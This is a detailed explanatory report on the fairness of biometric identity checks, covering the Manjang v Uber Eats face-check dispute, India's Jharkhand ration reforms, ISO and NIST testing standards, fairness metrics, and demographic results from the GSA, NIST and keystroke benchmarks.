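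No court decided between these accounts. In 2022 the employment judge refused Uber's request to throw out the claim, partly because Uber had produced no documents about the suspicious logins. The judge wanted full disclosure before anyone drew conclusions. The parties settled in March 2024, before the final hearing, so the case does not establish that the software was racially biased. EHRC's *Artificial Intelligence, equality law and human rights* notes that there was no admission of liability.

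Manjang was wrongly suspended and had no access to his Uber account for 139 days, from 30 April to 16 September 2021. Uber acknowledged that it had sent his complaint to the wrong team, which could not see the face-check records. It did not tell him when it restored his account, which it blamed on staff absences and confusion over whose job it was. Uber noticed the reactivation only after the press reported that he planned to sue.

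Manjang settled his claim about two and a half years after filing it. He said he could not have challenged such a large company without help from the EHRC, his union and his lawyers. A courier without that support might have found other work and left no public record of the mistake.

The two sides also disagreed about the log of 43 checks. Manjang's lawyers argued that it was incomplete because it left out attempts after which the app asked him for another selfie. Uber's witness said that the check had not worked on those attempts and that they did not count towards deactivation. Both statements could be true. A log that omits such attempts might show a courier passing nearly every check even if the app often made him try several times. Manjang's union, the App Drivers and Couriers Union, said the number of selfies Uber demanded amounted to racial harassment, according to BBC News' *Payout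 for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*.

### Food rations in Jharkhand

The strongest evidence on population-wide effects comes from India's public distribution system, which supplies subsidised food through local ration shops. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, studied reforms that made recipients prove their identity biometrically. They combined a randomised experiment in the state of Jharkhand with natural experiments, which use policy changes that researchers did not control. Corruption fell, but 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms.

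The same economists separated the effect of the identity check from that of later changes in a working paper in 2020. Their experiment covered 15 million beneficiaries, and chance determined which areas introduced the check first. Comparing those areas with the rest gave three results:

- **Leakage:** the check alone did not reduce the share of food that the government paid for but recipients never got.
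- **Cost to recipients:** collecting food became slightly more costly for the average beneficiary.
- **Exclusion:** beneficiaries who had not previously registered an ID received 10% less.

The stricter fingerprint check did not reduce leakage. It confirms only who is at the counter, so a dealer can still give the customer less than the full ration and sell the rest elsewhere.

Later, officials began using the shops' electronic transaction records to decide how much food to send them. Leakage then fell substantially, but so did the benefits people received. Suppose a shop used to get 100 kilograms of grain and pass on 80. After the reform it gets 80 and passes on 72. Leakage has fallen from 20 kilograms to 8, but households have lost 8 kilograms they were entitled to. The government's accounts show only that it saved 20 kilograms, so someone has to ask the households to find out how much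 of the saving came from them and how much from dealers.

The evidence on these later reforms is weaker than the evidence on the check itself, because it does not come from the randomised comparison. The figure of 1.5 to 2 million covers the reforms as a whole, not just failed fingerprint matches. Some beneficiaries lost food because their records were missing or unlinked, even if a scanner could have read their fingerprints. "At some point" could include both people who missed one month's ration and people who went without for much longer.

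Missing even one month of subsidised grain can be serious for a household that depends on it. The average effect of the ID check was small because most beneficiaries already had a registered ID, so the losses fell mainly on the minority who did not. Face recognition now raises similar concerns. Tyagi's *AI in Welfare Systems* describes how it is being introduced in Indian welfare programmes, including a system for tracking nutrition services, and warns that people may be excluded when it fails.

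### What official figures miss

Delay is the easiest of these harms to measure, but agencies often report it as an average. Che cites Singapore's immigration authority, which says the average clearance time at Changi Airport fell from 25 seconds to 10. That is a real improvement for most travellers, but the average would also be 10 seconds if 99 out of 100 people passed in 8 seconds and the other waited almost three and a half minutes. If the same travellers are delayed every time, they may be worse off than under the slower system.

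An access system's statistics rarely include the money and work people lose when they are wrongly refused. An operator can record that it suspended an account in April and restored it in September, but its logs do not include the wages the person lost in between.

Humiliation is even harder to find in an agency's records. If an officer admits a traveller after the passport gate fails, the agency may count the journey as a success. It would learn that the officer had made humiliating remarks only if the traveller complained, and someone who expects to use the same border again may not want to.

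People who give up can be missing from the figures. Someone who abandons an application halfway looks much like someone who changed their mind, and a person who never starts because they expect to fail creates no record at all. *A biometric system can be accurate and still fail an accessibility test* (Brown, 2026) makes the related point that a matcher's false non-match rate (FNMR) leaves out people who cannot provide a usable sample.

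When disabled users give up security because an access check doesn't work for them, the resulting harm is also hard to trace back to the check. If a thief empties a bank account through an unlocked phone, the bank may record a fraud, but it is unlikely to record that the owner had turned off the lock because she could not use it.

Che also reports that a face-checking product from iProov had a false rejection rate of 0.14% in a laboratory certification, with no separate results for people with facial differences. Face Equality International estimates that 72 million people worldwide, or about 0.9% of the population, have such a difference. If a gate refused one in ten of them and nobody else, its overall false rejection rate in a representative sample would be only about 0.09%. The certified figure therefore doesn't show whether iProov's product treats them badly.

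## How is a gate tested for fairness?

A fairness test compares a gate's errors across groups of people, such as women and men or younger and older users. The tester has to know which groups each participant belongs to and count the errors for each group separately. A single overall figure, like iProov's 0.14%, doesn't show differences between groups. ISO (2024) published an international standard for such tests, ISO/IEC 19795-10, in October 2024. It consolidated several years of competing proposals, according to *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026). DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI 19795-10* records that work on a revision began in January 2025. The standard explains how to measure differences between groups, but regulators and buyers decide how large a difference is acceptable.

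### Choosing groups and recruiting people

ISO requires a written plan before the test starts. The plan specifies the groups, the error rates to compare, how large a difference would matter and how many people the tester needs to detect it. This prevents the tester from trying several groupings afterwards and publishing the one that looks best.

The standard advises against working out someone's group from the biometric sample, for example by guessing ethnicity from a selfie. A lens that distorts the face could put a person in the wrong group and also lower their match score, creating a false link between the group and the error. In the GSA trial, participants stated their own race, gender and age, and chose their skin tone from the ten-shade Monk scale. Stored images often come with labels that somebody else chose. Police officers assigned the labels for the American mugshots used in a 2019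 NIST test of 126 algorithms, according to *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Howard, Laird and colleagues, 2022).

Testing narrow groups can uncover problems that testers would miss in broad ones, but narrow groups contain fewer people. The GSA trial compared five racial and ethnic groups, two genders, three age bands and three bands of skin tone. Splitting people by all four traits at once would give 90 groups, with about 44 people in each on average, far too few to measure a small error rate.

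GSA recruited through local outreach, social media and survey panels. Fatima and colleagues left out people who abandoned the trial for technical or personal reasons. As with bank customers who give up after a refusal, leaving them out could make a product look better than it is. If testers published the number of drop-outs in each group, readers could see whether one group dropped out more often.

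### Stored images or live users

The tester can run the matcher on stored images or, as GSA did, put live people through the whole gate. Testing on stored images is inexpensive, and the tester can run every algorithm on the same set. Ahmed and Imtiaz (2026), in *Beyond ROC-AUC*, scored about 59,000 genuine pairs and two million impostor pairs of faces from a public collection of 1,680 people. But this leaves out the camera, the document check and the liveness check, any of which could cause more refusals in one group than in another.

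A live test includes those steps but makes it harder to tell which one caused a difference. If a product refuses older people more often, the reason could be the matcher, their phones or the instructions on the screen. It therefore makes sense to use a live test to find out whether groups fare differently and component tests to find out why.

People's habits change, so a fair test of a behavioural gate builds each profile from early sessions and tries it on later ones. *Evaluating behavioral biometrics for continuous authentication* (2017) examined 25 papers, 13 of which broke this rule or trained the system on the same impostors used to test it. On real data, drawing the training samples at random from the whole period understated error rates by 81%, and training on the test impostors understated them by 63%. Random sampling probably understates errors most for users whose behaviour varies,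 since their profiles then include samples from the days on which the gate might have refused them.

*Common Evaluation Pitfalls in Touch-Based Authentication Systems* (Georgiev, Eberz and colleagues, 2022) warns about mixing phone models in a test. If every participant uses a different model, the software may be telling phones apart instead of people.

### One threshold for everyone

A real gate normally applies one threshold to all users, so a fairness test should do the same. *Fairness in Biometrics* (de Freitas Pereira and Marcel, 2020) illustrates why with an invented system that separates genuine users from impostors about equally well in three groups, but gives some groups lower scores overall. The system looks fair if each group has its own threshold. With a single threshold, chosen to accept one impostor in 1,000 overall, the false non-match rate (FNMR) is 0.1% in one group, 0.9%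 in another and 7.1% in the third.

An operator could use a separate threshold for each group, but the gate would first have to determine each user's group, and it could get that wrong. De Freitas Pereira and Marcel also doubt that treating groups differently in this way is ethical. NIST requires a fixed threshold and considers it infeasible to vary the threshold by group.

The tester should measure errors at the threshold the gate will actually use. Researchers often publish the area under the curve instead, which averages performance over all false match rates from 0 to 100%. Of that range, 99.9% lies above one false match in 1,000, where few operators would run a gate. In Ahmed and Imtiaz's comparison of two face matchers, FaceNet had the larger area under the curve, but ArcFace accepted more genuine users when both let in one impostor in 1,000.

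To measure false matches, testers usually compare people with others from the same group, because false matches between groups are much rarer. Pairing women mostly with men would make impostors look easier to catch than they are. ISO also covers failures to enrol or capture a usable sample, and the time each attempt takes, since a gate could accept two groups equally often but keep one waiting five times as long.

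### Three ways to summarise the differences

A buyer comparing dozens of products may want a single fairness figure for each. Three measures provide one by combining the differences between groups in false match rate (FMR) and false non-match rate (FNMR). In each measure, a weight α between 0 and 1 sets how much false matches count.

The Inequity Rate (IR), which NIST scientists proposed in 2021, uses ratios:

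IR = (highest FMR ÷ lowest FMR)^α × (highest FNMR ÷ lowest FNMR)^(1−α)

It equals 1 when all groups have the same error rates and has no upper limit.

The Fairness Discrepancy Rate (FDR), from de Freitas Pereira and Marcel, uses subtraction:

FDR = 1 − [α × (highest FMR − lowest FMR) + (1 − α) × (highest FNMR − lowest FNMR)]

Here 1 means equal treatment and 0 is the worst possible result.

Howard and colleagues proposed the Gini Aggregation Rate for Biometric Equitability (GARBE), which borrows the Gini coefficient that economists use for income inequality. For n groups, the Gini coefficient G is the sum of the gaps between every pair of groups, divided by n(n − 1) times the average rate. Then:

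GARBE = α × G(FMR) + (1 − α) × G(FNMR)

Zero means equal treatment, and 1 means that one group has all the errors.

Suppose a tester tries three matchers on the same three groups and sets α to 0.5. For matcher A, the FNMRs are 1%, 2% and 4%, and the FMRs are equal. The ratio of highest to lowest is 1 for the FMRs and 4 for the FNMRs, so the IR is the square root of 1 × 4, or 2. The FDR is 1 − 0.5 × 0.03, or 0.985. The gaps between the FNMRs are 1, 2 and 3 percentage points, which add up to 6, and the average FNMR is 2.33%, so G is 6 ÷ (3 × 2 × 2.33), or 0.43. The GARBE is half of that, or 0.21.

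| Matcher | FNMR by group | FMR by group | IR (equal = 1) | FDR (equal = 1) | GARBE (equal = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1%, 2%, 4% | 0.01% in all | 2.0 | 0.985 | 0.21 |
| B | 6%, 8%, 10% | 0.01% in all | 1.3 | 0.980 | 0.08 |
| C | 2% in all | 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1% | 10.0 | 0.9995 | 0.45 |

C is the fairest and B the least fair according to FDR, while IR and GARBE give the opposite order. C's false match rates differ a hundredfold, but they are all so small that the differences FDR uses are close to zero. Howard and colleagues found the same problem in the error rates of the 126 algorithms. False matches typically contributed as much as false non-matches to the FDR only when α was at least 0.99, so they have almost no effect on it when α is 0.5, which looks like an even weighting.

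IR and GARBE have a different weakness. Both rate B as fairer than A, although every group would be better off with A. A's highest FNMR for any group is 4%, while B's lowest is 6%. A gate that refused everybody would have equal error rates for all groups, so a fairness score is only useful alongside the error rates.

IR and FDR use only the highest and lowest rates, so they would not change if A refused 4% of its middle group instead of 2%. GARBE would improve from 0.21 to 0.17, even though the gate now refused that group twice as often. *Sum of Group Error Differences* (2024) notes that IR and FDR ranked its simulated systems correctly mainly because no group had an intermediate level of bias. IR is also undefined if a group has no errors, because the formula then divides by zero.

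The tester's choice of groups can also change the result. In an example from Howard and colleagues, three groups have 5, 5 and 10 errors, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.25. If the tester merges the first two groups, the counts become 10 and 10 and the coefficient falls to zero.

All these measures depend on the gate's decisions. Kotwal and Marcel (2023), in *Fairness Index Measures to Evaluate Bias in Biometric Recognition*, compare the match scores instead. This can give early warning that a group's genuine scores are only just above the threshold, so its members would be the first to be wrongly refused if the operator raised it. But a gap in scores between groups may not cause any refusals, so comparing scores can't replace measuring error rates.

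### NIST's limits

De Freitas Pereira and Marcel declined to say how high an FDR a fair system needs, because they found no legal or technical basis for a cut-off. NIST did set limits in July 2025, for identity proofing, in section 3.11 of SP 800-63A-4. Where a provider compares an applicant's face or other biometric with a claimed identity:

- The FMR must be 1 in 10,000 or better, and the FNMR 1 in 100 or better.
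- No demographic group may have a rate more than 25% worse than the whole population's. The groups must include sex, age and skin tone when these affect performance.
- Independent bodies, such as accredited laboratories, must test the algorithms periodically.
- The provider must also assess the technology in conditions close to real use, with similar users and devices.
- The provider must publish the results, though a summary is enough if it covers the required measures and groups.

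In NIST's example, if the FNMR is 0.006 for the whole population, no group's may exceed 0.0075. But the gap between two groups can be wider than 25%. If half of the users are women with an FNMR of 0.0075 and half are men with an FNMR of 0.0045, the overall FNMR is 0.006. The matcher meets the limit but wrongly rejects women about 67% more often than men.

These limits apply to matching errors. If a document check refused one group twice as often as another, the FNMR would not change, although the assessment in realistic conditions might reveal the difference.

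The rules for returning users are weaker on refusals. In its authentication volume, NIST applies the same false-match limit to every demographic group, but it only recommends a 5% ceiling on the FNMR and sets no limit on how much the FNMR may differ between groups. A login system could therefore meet the standard even if it rejected 2% of genuine attempts by one group and 10% by another.

### Differences that chance could produce

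Checking whether a matcher meets the 25% limit requires a very large test. If the true FNMR is 0.6% in one group and 0.75% in another, a tester who runs 1,000 attempts from each would expect 6 errors in the first and 7 or 8 in the second. In nearly three out of ten such tests, the group with the higher true rate would show fewer errors by chance.

Statisticians usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80% power, and a 5% risk of reporting one that doesn't exist. The usual formula for the number of attempts per group is:

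n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.006 and p₂ = 0.0075, n is about 47,000. If the tester knew the population's exact rate and only had to compare one group with it, about 22,000 attempts would be enough. The GSA trial had 3,991 participants in total.

These attempts must also be independent, and repeated attempts by one person are not. If 100 people make ten attempts each, and the correlation between attempts by the same person is 0.5, the 1,000 attempts provide about as much information as 182 independent ones (1,000 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5)). The two million impostor pairs in Ahmed and Imtiaz's face test are not independent either, because they came from only 1,680 people.

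A gate can make no errors in a test and still wrongly reject some people in use. If it accepts all 300 people tested who have a certain condition, its false rejection rate among everyone with that condition could still be close to 1%. At that rate, the chance of no errors in 300 independent attempts is 0.99^300, or about 5%.

Some common statistical methods understate this uncertainty. Many testers use the bootstrap, which draws thousands of new samples from the test's results and measures how much the error rate varies between them. If the results contain no errors, none of the new samples will either, so the method wrongly suggests that the rate is exactly zero. *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (2023) found that bootstrap intervals for the false rejection rate are too narrow when the rate is near zero. An older formula, the Wilson interval, was reliable once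 adjusted for repeated data.

Comparing many groups makes a false alarm more likely. Testers can compare two groups, or several at once, with standard significance tests such as those in *On Demographic Bias in Fingerprint Recognition* (2022). But the GSA trial had 13 overlapping categories. If a tester ran 13 independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, there would be a 49% chance of at least one.

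Fatima and colleagues dealt with this by using a single margin for all 13 categories. For each product, they redrew the participants at random 1,000 times, keeping each person's group labels and results together. Each time, they recorded the largest change in any category's refusal rate, and they set the margin so that chance would rarely produce a larger change. They called a product inequitable if any category's rate differed from the product's overall rate by more than the margin.

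The margins ranged from 4.5 to 8.2 percentage points. For the best product, which refused 10.5% of people overall, any group with a refusal rate between 6% and 15% counted as equitable. A group refused 14% of the time would have passed, despite being refused a third more often than average. "Equitable" in this trial means that the researchers found no difference larger than chance could explain, so a moderate difference could still exist. Very large tests can instead flag differences too small to matter, so a useful result includes the size of the difference as well as its uncertainty.

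### Why live logs mislead

An operator's own records don't necessarily solve the sample problem, even with millions of logins, because a log records that the gate refused an attempt but usually not whether the person was genuine. Operators often count a refusal as a stopped attack unless the person later proves who they are. The measured false rejection rate then depends on how easily people can get a refusal overturned.

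Suppose two groups each make 10,000 genuine attempts. The gate refuses 200 from the first group and 100 from the second. People in the first group find the helpline hard to use, so only 20 of the 200 prove their identity, compared with 80 of the 100 in the second.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine attempts refused | 200 | 100 |
| Refusals later overturned | 20 | 80 |
| Genuine attempts logged as attacks | 180 | 20 |
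| True false rejection rate | 2% | 1% |
| Rate according to the log | 0.2% | 0.8% |

The gate wrongly refuses the first group twice as often as the second, but in the log it appears to do so only a quarter as often. If the operator then trains a new model on these records, the model will learn from 180 examples in which genuine people in the first group are labelled as attackers.

ISO has strict requirements for establishing participants' true identities, and recommends collecting data specifically for the test. If the tester recruits people whose identities it has already checked, it knows that every refusal of one of them is an error. An operator could also take a random sample of refused attempts and try hard to find out who made them. There would still be some genuine people it could not trace, but it would no longer rely on complaints to find wrong refusals.

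Logs also rarely record race, disability or skin tone, and collecting that information from every customer would create a privacy risk. Logs are more useful for spotting sudden changes, such as a jump in refusals after a software update.

### People whose difference is not a listed category

A gate can treat every listed group equally and still wrongly refuse a small number of people most of the time. Suppose 0.5% of users have a facial condition that raises their FNMR to 60%, while everyone else's is 0.3%. The overall FNMR is 0.995 × 0.003 + 0.005 × 0.6, or about 0.6%. If the condition is equally common among women and men, at every age and in every skin tone, each of those groups also has an FNMR of about 0.6%. The matcher meets both of NIST's limits on false non-matches, and a fairness score based on those groups would be perfect.

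NIST's required categories do not include disability. ISO acknowledges that disabilities, diseases and injuries such as stroke, cleft lip and missing fingers can affect performance, but it does not explicitly discuss how to test for them.

Adding a category for facial differences would help, though it would be hard to fill by ordinary recruitment. Face Equality International estimates that 0.9% of the population has a facial difference. At that rate, a tester would need to recruit about 33,000 people at random to find 300. Working with patient groups would be faster. But a birthmark and facial paralysis may affect a matcher differently, so an average for the whole category could hide the people it fails most often.

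Testers can look for uneven errors without naming a cause in advance by reporting how errors are distributed among individual users. *Active Authentication of Keyboard Users* (2018) did this for 736 typists, using the average of each person's false rejection and false acceptance rates. The mean across typists was about 1%. About 22% had no errors, and only three had a rate above 10%. Because the measure combines both kinds of error, it doesn't show how often the gate wrongly refused those three, so a fairness report should list refusals separately.

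*Evaluating behavioral biometrics for continuous authentication* proposed calculating a Gini coefficient of errors across individual users instead of groups. In 16 data sets, errors that fell repeatedly on the same users were very common, and more so for eye movements than for touchscreen use. Adding certain distinctive features lowered the average error rate but concentrated the errors on fewer people, so a developer who looked only at the average would have kept those features.

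The Gini coefficient can mislead when each person makes only a few attempts. If a gate wrongly refuses each user at random on 1% of attempts, and each user tries 20 times, about 82% of users will have no refusals. The coefficient would be about 0.83, which looks very unequal even though the errors are purely random. A tester therefore has to compare the measured coefficient with the one that chance alone would produce.

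It is often clearer to publish how many users the gate refused once, twice, five times and so on. If everyone had a 1% chance of refusal, fewer than two people in a million would be refused five or more times in 20 independent attempts. If even three or four people in a trial of 1,000 are refused that often, something about them, their devices or their surroundings is almost certainly the cause, and the tester can ask them what happened. Repeated attempts by the same people add little to a comparison between groups, but they are essential for these counts, and are especially useful if the tester spreads them over several days.

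## What have fairness tests found?

Tests of complete identity-proofing products have found racial differences in some products but not others. Tests of face matchers alone have found that groups differ much more in false matches, which let impostors in, than in false non-matches, which keep genuine users out. The GSA trial, NIST's face tests and a typing benchmark with more than 185,000 people compare groups, but none reports error rates for disabled people.

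### Five products in the GSA trial

GSA recruited its 3,991 participants from across the US and its territories between August 2023 and April 2024, to test the products on most kinds of state identity card. Each person used their own phone to go through the process once with each of the five products, in random order, so tiredness or practice should not have favoured any one product. Fatima and colleagues gave the products animal names to keep the vendors anonymous. The team checked every transaction by hand for fraud, so nearly all the refusals it counted were probably wrong.

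| Product | False rejection rate | Range counted as equitable | 1.25 × overall rate | Groups outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 6.0–15.0% | 13.1% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 6.4–22.2% | 17.9% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 9.7–19.5% | 18.3% | Asian American and Pacific Islander people (refused less often) |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 10.3–21.3% | 19.8% | Black people and people with the darkest skin tones (refused more often) |
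| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 44.9–61.3% | 66.4% | None |

Each range is the product's overall rate plus or minus a margin that only 2.5% of the random bootstrap redraws exceeded. Small groups vary most between redraws, so they largely determine the margin for every group.

Badger and Wombat refused almost the same share of people, but the margin was 7.9 percentage points for Badger and 4.9 for Wombat, probably because Badger's results covered fewer people. If both products refused 20% of the people in some group, Wombat would count as inequitable in the study and Badger as equitable. The lack of inequitable results for Badger is therefore weaker evidence of fairness than the same finding for Marmot.

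Dingo was the only product that refused any group more often than chance could explain. Its two flagged groups probably consist largely of the same people, so they amount to roughly one finding. Hedgehog, Wombat and Badger also refused people with the darkest skin tones at rates close to the upper limit, which makes a real difference more plausible. But all these results came from the same 576 people using the same phones, so the results are not independent.

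The camera may be one cause. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page of test results by group, lists under-exposure of dark-skinned people among the causes of false non-matches. Fatima and colleagues left the analysis of causes for later work, so the problem could also come from the document check or the liveness check.

### The 25% limit applied to the trial

NIST's 25% limit for identity proofing covers only matching errors, so it does not strictly apply to these refusal rates. If it did, Dingo's ceiling would be 19.75% (15.8% × 1.25), which is lower than the study's upper bound of 21.3%. The ceilings for Marmot, Badger and Wombat would also be lower than the study's. The study counted Badger as equitable, but its refusal rate for people with the darkest skin tones was close to 22.2%, which would probably exceed its 17.9% ceiling.

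Differences this large are much easier to detect than the tiny ones between good matchers. If Dingo's true refusal rate for a group of 576 people were 15.8%, the measured rate would reach 19.75% by chance in only about one test in 200.

### Is equal failure fair?

Hedgehog refused more than half of all participants, and no group fell outside its range. It therefore meets the study's statistical definition of equitable treatment, but Fatima and colleagues judged it the least reliable of the five.

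Replacing Dingo with Hedgehog to make access more equal could harm the people the change was meant to help. Suppose Dingo refuses 25% of Black applicants and 14% of everyone else. A Black applicant would then have a 75% chance of getting in with Dingo and about a 47% chance with Hedgehog, even though Hedgehog puts no group at a clear disadvantage relative to the others.

Equal refusal rates can also cause unequal harm. If an online check fails, someone who lives near a government office can go there instead, while someone who can't travel may lose the benefit.

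Hedgehog's equality is also quite loose, since it could refuse one group 46% of the time and another 60% and both would be within its range. The 25% limit is even weaker here, because the highest refusal rate it allows rises with the overall rate, to 66.4%. It makes more sense to set a maximum refusal rate first and then compare groups, as NIST does for matchers by capping the false non-match rate (FNMR) at 1%.

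### What the trial leaves uncertain

The true refusal rates may be higher than the published ones, because the people who dropped out may have been less comfortable with the technology, as Fatima and colleagues suggest.

The published results also leave out how many impostors each product admitted. The team submitted known fraudulent attempts throughout the trial to keep vendors from tuning their products to approve everyone, but excluded them from the results. Marmot may have refused fewer people because it was more accurate or because its threshold was lower.

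### Later US government tests

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has since tested the components of identity proofing separately in its Remote Identity Validation Rally. In the selfie-matching part, 1,632 volunteers took selfies on consumer smartphones at a test facility in Maryland, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Systems from 16 vendors compared the selfies with identity documents. Ten of the 16 met all the minimum performance thresholds and five met the stricter goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Some systems had trouble cropping the face from the picture of the document before the comparison.

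Document checks did much worse. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* describes a test of seven systems in which only one met the target for false acceptances and only one, a different system, met the target for false rejections. Document checks may therefore have caused many of the refusals in the GSA trial. But DHS and GSA didn't name the products they tested, so outsiders can't tell whether any were in both tests.

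These pass counts do not show whether the errors affected some groups more than others. In an earlier DHS demonstration, error rates varied significantly with the type of smartphone, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. If cheaper phones cause more refusals, a gate could refuse poorer people more often even if it treated every racial group alike. GSA asked its participants about household income and recorded their phones' camera resolution, but Fatima and colleagues compared results only by race, gender, age and skin tone.

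### Face matchers: large differences in false matches

NIST last updated its tables of demographic differences in March 2025. To measure false matches, it compares good portraits of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. NIST sets one threshold for each algorithm so that the overall false match rate (FMR) is about 1 in 33,000. The comparisons cover 50 groups, based on two sexes, five age groups and five regions.

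The differences are very large, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a policy report that summarises the tables. The top-performing algorithm had an FMR of about 1 in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about 1 in 50 for West African women over 65. On average, the ten best algorithms had these differences:

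- **Region of birth:** the FMR was about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans.
- **Sex:** it was about 4.6 times as high for women as for men.
- **Age:** it was about 2.9 times as high for people over 65 as for people aged 20 to 35.

In June 2026, Grother showed a similar spread for another algorithm, from 2023. Its false match rate was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65.

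False non-matches vary much less between groups than false matches do, and the two errors tend to have different causes. NIST explains that false non-matches depend heavily on picture quality, which can suffer when nobody adjusts the camera for a very tall or short person. False matches differ between groups even when the pictures are good, because an algorithm gives higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from some groups than from others. One possible reason is that its training data included too few people from those groups. Grother notes that some Chinese algorithms have low FMRs on Chinese faces, which fits this explanation.

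The largest known differences in face matching are therefore in how well it protects people from impostors. A West African woman over 65 may be no more likely than anyone else to fail a match against her own photo, but another woman of her age and background is far more likely to pass as her.

Fixing this could cause more wrong refusals. To get an FMR of 1 in 10,000 for every group, an operator would have to raise the top algorithm's threshold until the rate for West African women over 65 fell 200-fold. That would increase false non-matches, possibly for everyone.

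The difference between women and men alone could put a system over NIST's 25% limit for identity proofing. If women's false match rate is 4.6 times men's and each sex accounts for half of the comparisons, the women's rate is 64% above the overall rate.

### How far the face results can be trusted

There are good reasons to doubt the exact ratios. The Federation of American Scientists points out that there is less data on narrow groups such as West African women over 65, and that dividing one noisy estimate by another adds to the noise. Cameras and lighting may also differ between countries. If an official attaches the wrong name to a visa photo, a correct match can look like a false one, and such labelling mistakes may be more common in some countries.

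Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a face recognition company, told the Federation that in practice his company sees racial differences of about 1.5 times. This figure deserves less weight than NIST's because it comes from a vendor and has no published data behind it. The two figures may also measure different things, because NIST pairs people only with others from the same group.

The Federation compared successive software versions from several leading developers and found that some developers had reduced the differences substantially, while others had made no progress or got worse. Large differences are therefore not inevitable, but a buyer can't assume that the latest version is fairer.

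The small variation between groups in false non-match rates may not hold for selfies. NIST measures these errors by comparing airport entry photos with good portraits, and photos people take at home are often worse. The Federation cites a comparison in which the false non-match rate rose from about 1 in 500 with mugshots to about 1 in 30 when the software compared kiosk photos with visa photos. It also says there is some evidence that group differences grow as the task gets harder. NIST's results are therefore compatible with Dingo refusing dark-skinned people more often.

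Age can greatly affect error rates when the stored photo is old. Grother describes a test in which software searched 1.6 million border photos for people it had enrolled ten years earlier. Among people enrolled as young teenagers, it missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males. A gate that compares one selfie with one document has an easier task, so its error rates would probably be lower. But someone in their early twenties whose document photo dates from their early teens could still be harder to match than an older adult.

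### Fingerprints

Group differences seem smaller for fingerprints. *On Demographic Bias in Fingerprint Recognition* compared Black and white women and men in two databases of 15,468 and 1,014 people. The differences shrank as the matchers became more accurate, and the researchers attribute what remained mainly to a few poor-quality prints. Harvey also found that a few fingers caused many of the errors. If so, better scans of those fingers could help more than retraining the matcher for a whole group.

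The larger database came from police records. Only 762 of the people in it, about 5%, were Black women, so it is less informative about them than its overall size suggests.

### Typing

The largest fairness test of a behavioural method is *Keystroke Verification Challenge (KVC)* (Stragapede, Vera-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023), a public benchmark built from the typing of more than 185,000 people. Developers train their models on typing from most of these people and test them on 15,000 desktop typists and 5,000 phone typists who were not in the training data.

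For each person, the model receives five typed sentences as a profile, each about 48 characters long. It then compares the profile with ten more sentences by the same person and 20 by impostors. Half of the impostor sentences come from people of the same gender and age group. These were the best results from two models that the researchers tried, TypeNet on desktops and TypeFormer on phones:

| | Desktop | Phone |
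|---|---|---|
| Equal error rate | 6.8% | 9.5% |
| FNMR when 10% of impostors get in | 3.5% | 8.5% |
| FNMR when 1% of impostors get in | 39.6% | 67.7% |

A login system that relied on one of these models and admitted only one impostor in 100 would reject about two in five genuine attempts on desktops and two in three on phones, which would make the model unusable as the only check. These results are from 2023, and the organisers planned to keep the benchmark open to new entries, so newer models may do better.

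Giving each person their own threshold cut the equal error rate to 2.7% on desktops and 5.3% on phones. These error rates are probably too low, because the researchers chose each threshold using the same scores they used to measure the errors. The operator of a real gate would have to choose the thresholds in advance.

Stragapede and colleagues compared 12 groups, split by two genders and six age bands. On desktops, TypeNet's accuracy ranged from 91.7% for women aged 45 to 79 to 93.8% for boys aged 10 to 13. On phones, the accuracy of a version of TypeFormer ranged from 86.5% for girls aged 14 to 17 to 90.9% for men aged 45 to 79. The researchers suggest that generations may differ in how comfortable they are with phones, but did not test this explanation.

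On desktops, the error rate was about a third higher for the worst-off group than for the best-off group (8.35% against 6.25%). On phones, it was about 50% higher (13.5% against 9.1%). One of the paper's fairness measures makes these differences look negligible because it divides the highest group accuracy by the lowest, giving 1.02 on desktops and 1.05 on phones, where 1 means equality. The error rates include both rejected users and accepted impostors, so they don't show which groups the models wrongly rejected more often.

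The other measures also look worse on phones. Averaged over all tested versions, the Inequity Rate was 1.36 on desktops and 2.44 on phones, and GARBE rose from 0.06 to 0.14. The Fairness Discrepancy Rate barely changed, from 0.96 to 0.95.

### Who is missing from the tests

| Test | What it tests | Groups it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Fatima and colleagues | Complete identity-proofing products | Race and ethnicity, gender, age, skin tone |
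| NIST | Face matchers | Sex, age, region of birth |
| *On Demographic Bias in Fingerprint Recognition* | Fingerprint matchers | Race, gender |
| Stragapede and colleagues | Typing matchers | Age, gender |

None of these tests reports error rates for disabled users. Another large test may do so, possibly one a vendor has kept private. Without such a test, the evidence about disabled users comes mainly from small surveys and interviews.

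NIST can only compare groups that its image records identify. The photographs in NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) came with the person's sex and age, plus race for mugshots and country of birth for the other sets. Without a record of who has facial paralysis or a cleft lip, NIST can't measure how often a matcher fails those people, even with millions of photographs.

GSA was in a better position, because it surveyed its participants and could have asked about facial differences. If these were as common among participants as Face Equality International estimates for the general population (0.9%), about 36 participants had one. Suppose Marmot had refused 11 of the 36, or 31%. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 18% to 47%, which is enough to conclude that Marmot refused them more often than its average of 10.5%, but not by how much. Detecting a smaller difference, such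 as 15% against 10.5%, would have required many more people.

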